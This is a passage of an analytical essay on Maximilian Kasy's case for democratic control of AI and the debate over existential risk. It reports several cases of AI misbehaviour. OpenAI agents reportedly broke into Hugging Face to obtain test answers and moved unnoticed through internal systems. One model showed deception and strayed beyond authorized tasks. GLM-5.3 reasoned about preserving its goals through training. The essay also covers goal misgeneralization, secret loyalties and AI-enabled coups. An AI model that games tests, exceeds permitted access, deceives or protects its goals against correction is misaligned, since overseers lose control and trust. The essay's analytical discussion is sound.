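Facebook, for example, would have to state that it maximizes ad clicks, and the US immigration agency ICE might have to state that it maximizes deportations. Kasy compares this to the standardized financial reports that companies already have to produce.

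Kasy distinguishes this from two other ways to explain AI. Engineers want to know how a neural network turns inputs into outputs, which is often still an open scientific question. A rejected job applicant wants to know why they were rejected. For democratic control, Kasy thinks people mainly need to know what the system optimizes, what actions it can choose from and what information it uses, all of which they can understand without knowing how the network works. A reviewer for the socialist Spring Magazine considers this distinction the book's greatest contribution to social movements, and argues that workers can hope to win control of AI only if they know what it is meant to achieve.

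A useful disclosure would need more detail than Kasy's examples. In the earlier example of two social media posts, the feed showed the more upsetting one because the company gave no weight to whether users were upset. A disclosure that said only "We maximize engagement" would hide that choice, so the company would have to publish what it measures and how much weight it gives each measure. An auditor would have to check that the company was using the objective it disclosed. Even then, as Tao objects, a trained model's behavior may differ from its formal objective.

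### Letting affected people decide

For the second step, Kasy favors sortition, choosing decision-makers by lot, as courts choose juries. A small random group would represent the people affected by a system. Its members would receive pay, time and access to experts, and then make binding decisions about the system's objective. Another option is liquid democracy, in which people vote on each question themselves or delegate their vote to someone else, who can delegate it further.

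Kasy cites Ireland as a precedent for sortition. He said in the Stone Center interview that 100 randomly selected people met there for a year, heard from all sides and recommended liberalizing measures on marriage equality, abortion and birth control.

That account treats two separate bodies as one. Ireland's Convention on the Constitution, which backed same-sex marriage in 2013, had 66 randomly selected citizens, 33 politicians and a chair. The Citizens' Assembly, which backed wider access to abortion in 2017, had 99 citizens and a chair. Neither could bind the government or parliament, and voters made the final decisions in referendums in 2015 and 2018. The Irish cases show that randomly selected people can deliberate on divisive questions. They are weaker evidence for Kasy's proposal, because his councils would have the final say, often over private companies.

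Autor expects readers to be skeptical of more democracy, given the state of Western democracies. Kasy answers that democratic control need not mean control by national governments. Parents could help set the objectives of a school's software, workers those of their employer's, and residents those of their police department's. He expects less partisan conflict over such questions than over what Facebook should show the whole country. He may be right about schools, but policing is a partisan issue in many places.

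### Who decides for a general-purpose model?

Geyiktepe gives Kasy's example of a university that uses an algorithm to choose students. The algorithm could maximize average test scores, promote social mobility or correct historical injustices. A council could debate these clear alternatives, but its organizers would still have to decide whether to include school pupils who might apply in later years.

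A chatbot that serves a billion people raises harder problems. If its developer disclosed only that the model was trained to predict the next word and earn high ratings, the public would learn very little. The important choices are the criteria raters use, which affect the model's answers on subjects from medicine to politics.

It is also unclear who should be on the council. If organizers drew 100 people at random from a billion users, a group of ten million (1% of users) would have a 37% chance of getting no seat. Organizers could reserve seats for such groups, but they would have to decide which groups count. A draw among users would also miss people who are affected by the chatbot but don't use it, such as job applicants whom an employer screens with it.

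Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, offer a partial solution based on social choice theory, the study of how to combine conflicting preferences into one decision. They propose that each use of a general-purpose system be authorized separately. The job applicants would then have a say in the screening tool but not in a medical chatbot built on the same model. This fits Kasy's preference for local control, but it works less well for training data and rating criteria, which a developer may choose once for thousands of later uses.

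Bachmann and colleagues also identify points in a system's development where people could vote, and match them to voting methods:

| Stage | What people could decide | Possible method |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization | Whether to allow a use, and what standards the system must meet | Voting for a set of standards, with the median vote setting each threshold |
| Data | The mix of data types, and which types to exclude | Dividing shares in line with people's preferences |
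| Labeling | How to handle disagreement among raters | Majority or other voting rules, or keeping the range of answers |
| Model design | How to trade accuracy against energy use or ease of explanation | Voting among workable designs, or a right to veto some of them |
| Fine-tuning | Which principles the model follows | Voting for a set of principles |
| Use | Which outside sources the model consults | Dividing shares among sources, with vetoes |

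The method affects how easily people can manipulate the result. Suppose five people propose limits on the difference in error rates between two groups of job applicants: 1, 2, 3, 5 and 20 percentage points. The median is 3 and the average is 6.2. If the last person proposes 90 instead, the average rises to 20.2 but the median stays at 3.

They also propose tests of whether a finished system responds to the people it affects. One test compares the system's output with and without a person's stated preferences, to check that taking part never leaves that person worse off. Equal treatment is not enough, since a system could treat everyone equally by ignoring them all.

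The framework makes Kasy's second step more concrete, but it leaves open who the stakeholders are and how much weight each should get. Bachmann and colleagues suggest settling these questions democratically too, perhaps through a council with expert advisers, though somebody would still have to choose its members. They also warn that developers could use technical requirements as a reason to ignore public opinion, a particular risk if companies ran the votes themselves.

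### Ownership and control

In the summer of 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders announced that he was working on a plan to put 50% of the largest AI firms into public ownership. Trump had also argued for the government to take large stakes in these companies. *Don’t Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* (2026), part of a debate in the American socialist magazine Jacobin, objected that state ownership would not by itself let workers or the public make any decisions. It also cited Cecilia Rikap's argument that American nationalization would be unjust to the rest of the world, whose data also went into the models.

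Kasy agrees that ownership and control are different and says there is no need to nationalize OpenAI. He would rather shift control gradually, one school, workplace or platform at a time. Giorgos Galanis uses more confrontational language in *Humanity Needs Democratic Control of AI*, his Jacobin review of the book, where he calls for "seizing democratic control of the means of prediction".

Others prefer to bargain with the companies or build alternatives. The Institute for Family Studies (2026), an American think tank that promotes marriage and family life, wants a legal right for communities to bargain collectively over their data. Its support suggests that collective control could appeal beyond the left. *AI as commons* cites Kasy but calls for public funding of models that communities own and run. Such models would not give communities a say over the systems that employers, insurers and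 police already use on them.

To get that say, people would need the kind of leverage Kasy describes. For example, a union that learned its employer's scheduling software minimized wages could make a specific demand, but it might still have to strike to win it. Kasy acknowledges in the book's introduction that he offers no detailed blueprint for democratic institutions, and writes that people will have to fight for them.

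## The dispute over existential risk, 2023 to 2026

Kasy thinks people are less likely to fight for control of AI if they believe the machines are the main danger. He argues that stories in which AI escapes human control and threatens humanity make its development seem inevitable and draw attention away from the people who choose what it does. The main reply to this kind of argument is that people can choose a system's objective and still fail to control the system.

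### Kasy's case against takeover stories

An AI system maximizes a number that someone has chosen, and Kasy writes in the book's introduction that somebody must "quite literally" type this objective into a computer. He expects most harm to come from systems that serve their owners' objectives well, against other people's interests. His January 2026 brief gives the example of two systems, Lavender and "Where is Daddy", that selected bombing targets in Gaza and predicted when fathers would be at home with their children; if his account is right, people died because these systems worked as intended.

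Kasy's view of AI takeover has hardened. In the April 2024 version of his working paper, he wrote that scenarios like Bostrom's paperclip story "might not be our most immediate concern". In a footnote he set aside the "singularity", the idea that AI will improve itself explosively once it reaches human level. He accepted that a slightly wrong objective can do damage, but thought the misalignment was often between the people who set the objective and the rest of society.

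In November 2025, the Stone Center asked Kasy whether there was any chance of something like HAL, the computer that kills astronauts in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. "I don't think so," he replied, because "that's not how this technology works". He said that takeover stories serve certain interests by hiding "a Wizard of Oz behind the veil".

Kasy directs this criticism at both "AI boomers", who expect AI to cure cancer and solve climate change, and "AI doomers", who expect it to eliminate humanity. He argues that both groups assume that AI's arrival is inevitable, that intelligence has a single dimension, that there is a threshold of human intelligence, and that AI will improve itself once it passes that threshold.

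In his slides from fall 2025, Kasy lists four popular stories that he thinks prevent change. He calls them ideological, meaning that they present one group's interests as everyone's, choices as necessities, or social relationships as technical ones.

| Story | What Kasy thinks it does |
|---|---|
| Humans are in conflict with machines | Hides conflicts within society |
| AI will set off an "intelligence explosion" | Makes human choices look like an autonomous process |
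| Only experts understand AI | Prevents democratic control of tech companies |
| If we don't build it, China will | Makes AI's development look politically inevitable |

The first two stories include predictions about what AI will do, and a prediction can be true even if it suits the people who repeat it. In his slides, Kasy also leaves open whether anyone spreads the stories on purpose, asking, "Intentional obfuscation by tech players?"

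Kasy's claim that these stories divert attention from conflicts among people is easier to test. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, agrees that fears of malicious superintelligence have overshadowed political and economic risks. But Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, found no such effect in survey experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. The experiments measured only the public's worries, so lawmakers' attention could still have shifted.

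### Takeover by a system with a chosen objective

People's choice of AI's objectives doesn't rule out a takeover, because people also choose them in the best-known takeover stories. Somebody told Bostrom's AI to make paperclips, and in Kasy's own summary of *2001*, HAL kills the crew to safeguard the mission. These machines are dangerous because of the methods they use to reach a goal that someone gave them.

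The 2026 breach of Hugging Face was a real but much smaller case of this kind, because OpenAI's models broke in to get the answers to a test. In a 2026 essay in Common Dreams, a progressive American news site, a longtime activist writes that the AI agents also moved through OpenAI's internal systems unnoticed. They left one another more than 100,000 messages about vulnerabilities and methods of attack. The activist argues that the systems need not have been conscious or evil, because they "pursued the objectives they had been given" in ways their creators did not anticipate or control.

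Kasy's work on measurement can explain this, since a test score doesn't measure the damage done in achieving it. But in the 2024 paper he argued that unmeasured harms get worse as systems get better at optimizing. That is close to the doomers' reasoning, and he doesn't explain why the harm would stop short of a loss of control.

### Training objectives and learned goals

Tao, a philosopher at KU Leuven, objected that a system may also fail to pursue the objective its makers chose. Tao added that publishing a model's code and parameters doesn't solve the problem, because people may still be unable to tell why it made a particular decision.

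Autor (2026) sides with Kasy. He compares Musk's technical explanation for Grok's Nazi propaganda to the Wizard of Oz telling people to ignore the man behind the curtain, but does not discuss whether a model can learn goals that its owner didn't choose.

LessWrong and the EA Forum, two websites where people concerned about existential risk often debate it, seem to have published no full review of Kasy's book, and Kasy lists none from either site. The other replies here therefore answer the same argument but are not addressed to him. *Doctorow's Reverse Centaur belongs inside AI safety*, published on the EA Forum, disputes the similar claim that AI risk is invented, which the technology activist Cory Doctorow makes in a 2026 book.

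The technical reply is that the objective is part of the scoring procedure used in training, and nobody installs it in the finished model as a goal. An algorithm scores a model's behavior and adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Two models that behave identically in every training situation get identical scores, even if they would behave differently elsewhere, so the scores don't favor the one with the intended goal.

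Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an AI agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game that rewards the player for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. It still avoided obstacles competently, so it had kept its skills but used them for the wrong goal.

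To see why, suppose the coin is worth one point. During training, a model that seeks the coin and a model that always runs right both average one point per level. If the designers move the coin in 2% of levels and the second model misses it every time, that model's average falls to 0.98, so training can select against it. Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin in a small share of training levels greatly reduced the problem. But designers can do this only if they have thought of the difference between the two goals, which is much harder with a chatbot than with a game that has one coin.

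The researchers wanted the agent to get the coin and rewarded it for doing so. Neither better measurement nor a more democratic choice of objective would have helped.

### Evidence from 2026

Three reports from late 2026 suggest that the makers of advanced models still have trouble controlling what their models learn. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) describes how OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, and the Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks. OpenAI had as much data, compute, expertise and energy as almost anyone, and still produced a model it wasn't willing to release.

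In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (October 2026), the safety lab Apollo Research reported that a Chinese model occasionally reasoned, unprompted, about how its actions during training would shape future models. It seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted, which is a fairly reassuring motive. But Apollo warned that a model could use the same reasoning to preserve bad goals.

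Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape the character of Anthropic's model Claude often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is similar to the problem in CoinRun, since a model that behaves well in training may behave differently in other situations.

None of this establishes that a takeover will happen. OpenAI's tests caught the problem before release, GLM-5.3 reasoned this way only occasionally, and a model can behave inconsistently without seeking power. To take over, a system would need harmful aims that persist across situations and the ability to defeat people who try to stop it. But the reports do count against Kasy's assumption that whoever controls the inputs gets a system that does what they chose.

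### What owners still decide

Kasy could reasonably reply that owners still choose what to build and release. Executives at OpenAI decided to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026). The public had no vote on either decision. If advanced models are hard to control, it matters even more who decides how much testing is enough.

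The risk of losing control can also involve a conflict of interest between a model's owner and the public. Suppose, with invented numbers, that releasing a model would earn its owner $10 billion but carry a 1% chance of an accident that would destroy the owner's $50 billion company and cost the public $5 trillion. The owner's expected loss is $0.5 billion, so releasing the model is profitable. The public's expected loss is $50 billion, so most people would want the owner to wait, even if everyone agreed about the odds.

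The interests of AI's owners and the public diverge less over an accident that would kill the owners too. Even then, an owner who expects a rival to release a similar model anyway may see little point in waiting.

The reply also depends on owners knowing what they are releasing. OpenAI was able to stop GPT-6.1 Astra because testing revealed a problem. If a model behaved well in tests but badly afterward, its owner would still have chosen to release it, but without knowing how it would behave. A democratic council would have the same problem.

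### Do "doomers" think AI is inevitable?

Kasy's charge that doomers treat AI as inevitable doesn't fit some of the most prominent ones. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues for an international ban on building superintelligence, which would make no sense if they thought nobody could prevent it from being built. As *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review* explains, their prediction that everyone will die is conditional on someone building a superintelligence with techniques and understanding like today's.

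They don't need to assume that intelligence has a single dimension either. They define superintelligence as a machine that "exceeds every human at almost every mental task", and a machine could meet that definition while being much further ahead at some tasks than at others.

The economist Jakub Growiec, who supports a pause, writes that the barriers to one are "all socio-political, not technological". This is close to Kasy's view that technology is not fate. The essay in Common Dreams also argues that ever more powerful AI is not inevitable, because the largest models depend on scarce chips and on data centers that need permits, electricity and water. It proposes a moratorium on new facilities meant for training the largest models until their developers meet enforceable standards. Yudkowsky and Soares would enforce their ban by controlling advanced chips. Between them, the two proposals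 use compute and energy, two of Kasy's four means of prediction, as leverage.

The charge fits some other people better. The Dutch historian Rutger Bregman, in *An Inconvenient Truth About AI* (2026), takes the dangers of AI seriously but opposes a moratorium because it "doesn't work". He argues that if California stops data centers, companies will build them in Texas, and if Texas stops them too, companies will build them in Abu Dhabi. Bregman wants governments to evaluate advanced models, negotiate treaties and build their own AI.

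The claim that AI will improve itself is harder to judge. Bregman reports that AI writes more than 90% of the code at leading labs, and that Anthropic's cofounder Jack Clark sees a 60% chance that by 2028 AI will be building more powerful AI on its own. But Bregman says every step still requires humans. Whether that will change is an open forecasting question, and Kasy can't settle it by showing who benefits from the story that AI will improve itself.

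### Human power as an existential risk

Some researchers who worry about existential risk also worry about human institutions and power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could lose control without any AI system planning a takeover. Companies and governments serve people partly because they need workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI fills more of these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to people's interests. These changes can reinforce one another. For example, a company that replaces its workers with AI can spend some of the savings on lobbying against rules that would protect workers.

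Bregman makes a similar argument by analogy with the "resource curse". Rulers who live on oil money don't need their citizens' taxes, so they can ignore their citizens' demands. Bregman credits Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine with the term "intelligence curse" for the version in which AI replaces oil.

Kasy has a similar concern about lost self-determination, but he assumes that some people remain in charge. Kulveit and colleagues describe competition that could push owners to hand their decisions to AI, because those who refuse will fall behind. Eventually even the owners might have little influence, and Kasy's question of who picks the objective might have no good answer.

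Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) consider the opposite danger in *AI-Enabled Coups*. A leader who wants to seize power normally needs soldiers and officials, who can refuse, but AI systems that replaced them might obey a single person. The researchers also warn that somebody could train a secret loyalty into a system, or that a small group could keep the most capable systems for itself. They recommend rules against using AI to seize power, audits for secret loyalties, and wider access to advanced capabilities.

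In these scenarios the AI does exactly what some person wants, which fits Kasy's argument well. But secret loyalties are a problem for his proposal that companies disclose their objectives. A company could publish a harmless objective and still train its model to serve its chief executive. An auditor would need technical methods for detecting what the model had learned, which alignment researchers are trying to develop.

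People can evidently worry about both AI takeover and human power. In an EA Forum discussion of *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, one commenter counts human coups and concentration of power among "existential-level challenges" and adds that strategies against AI takeover ideally shouldn't make those risks worse.

Tao adds that generative AI might make the public less able to govern it. Persuasive text, fake images and personalized misinformation can affect what people believe before they vote or join a citizens' council. Tao therefore wants to protect the conditions that make democracy possible as well as put AI under democratic control. The review doesn't estimate how much AI affects people's beliefs. Kasy's councils might resist this influence better than ordinary elections, because members would have time to question experts in person, but AI would already have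 influenced the beliefs they arrived with.

### The charge of denial on the left

Bregman accuses the left of treating AI the way the right once treated climate change. He argues that prominent critics dismissed language models as "stochastic parrots" that only imitate, then kept changing their objections as the models improved. To show this improvement, he cites METR's finding that in 2022 AI could complete coding tasks that take people about 30 seconds, and by 2026 it could complete tasks that take them 12 hours.

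Part of this charge applies to Kasy. His introduction cites Timnit Gebru's warning about stochastic parrots, and the 2026 brief cites a *New Yorker* essay that called ChatGPT a blurry JPEG of the web. Bregman names both as examples of denial. Kasy's prediction that scarce data would limit AI was also too pessimistic for tasks whose results a program can check. But he has never treated AI as harmless or useless, and he and Bregman both fear that a few owners will gain too much power.

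Others on the left disagree about how seriously to take the technology. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* supports Bregman's complaint, arguing that the left has largely refused to engage seriously with AI. In *Left-Bashing in the AI Bubble*, Jutel (2026) calls the industry "a monstrous waste of money and resources" built on monopolizing human intellectual and creative work.

Other progressives worry about both the machines and the people who own them. The Common Dreams essay warns of human extinction but also asks "aligned with whom?", since an AI that perfectly obeyed a dictator could be terrible for everyone else. It calls for licenses and independent safety evaluations before companies train large new systems. US Senator Bernie Sanders, in *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's warning that nobody knows how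 to make sure machines won't turn against people. Sanders also objects to a handful of billionaires transforming society without democratic input, and blames Congress's failure to act on the more than $185 million the industry has spent.

### Four combinations

Whether a system follows its makers and who controls it are separate questions, which gives four combinations:

| | A few people have control | The people affected share control |
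|---|---|---|
| **The system follows its makers** | A feed maximizes ad clicks despite the harm to users, or a leader uses obedient AI to seize power | The system pursues an objective that the people affected chose |
| **The system does not follow its makers** | A company loses control of a model, and the public had no say in the risk | A citizens' council chooses the objective, but the model learns a different goal |

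Kasy focuses on the top row and wants to move from narrow control to shared control. Even under shared control, a majority could choose an objective that hurts a minority. Alignment researchers want to move from the bottom row to the top. If they succeed while control stays narrow, owners will get more reliable systems, and so will anyone planning the kind of coup that Davidson and colleagues describe.

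If control becomes shared but alignment remains unsolved, a council could control a model like GPT-6.1 Astra and have no better way than OpenAI to make it behave as intended. The council might be more willing to delay the release, though, because its members would face the risk without collecting the profit.
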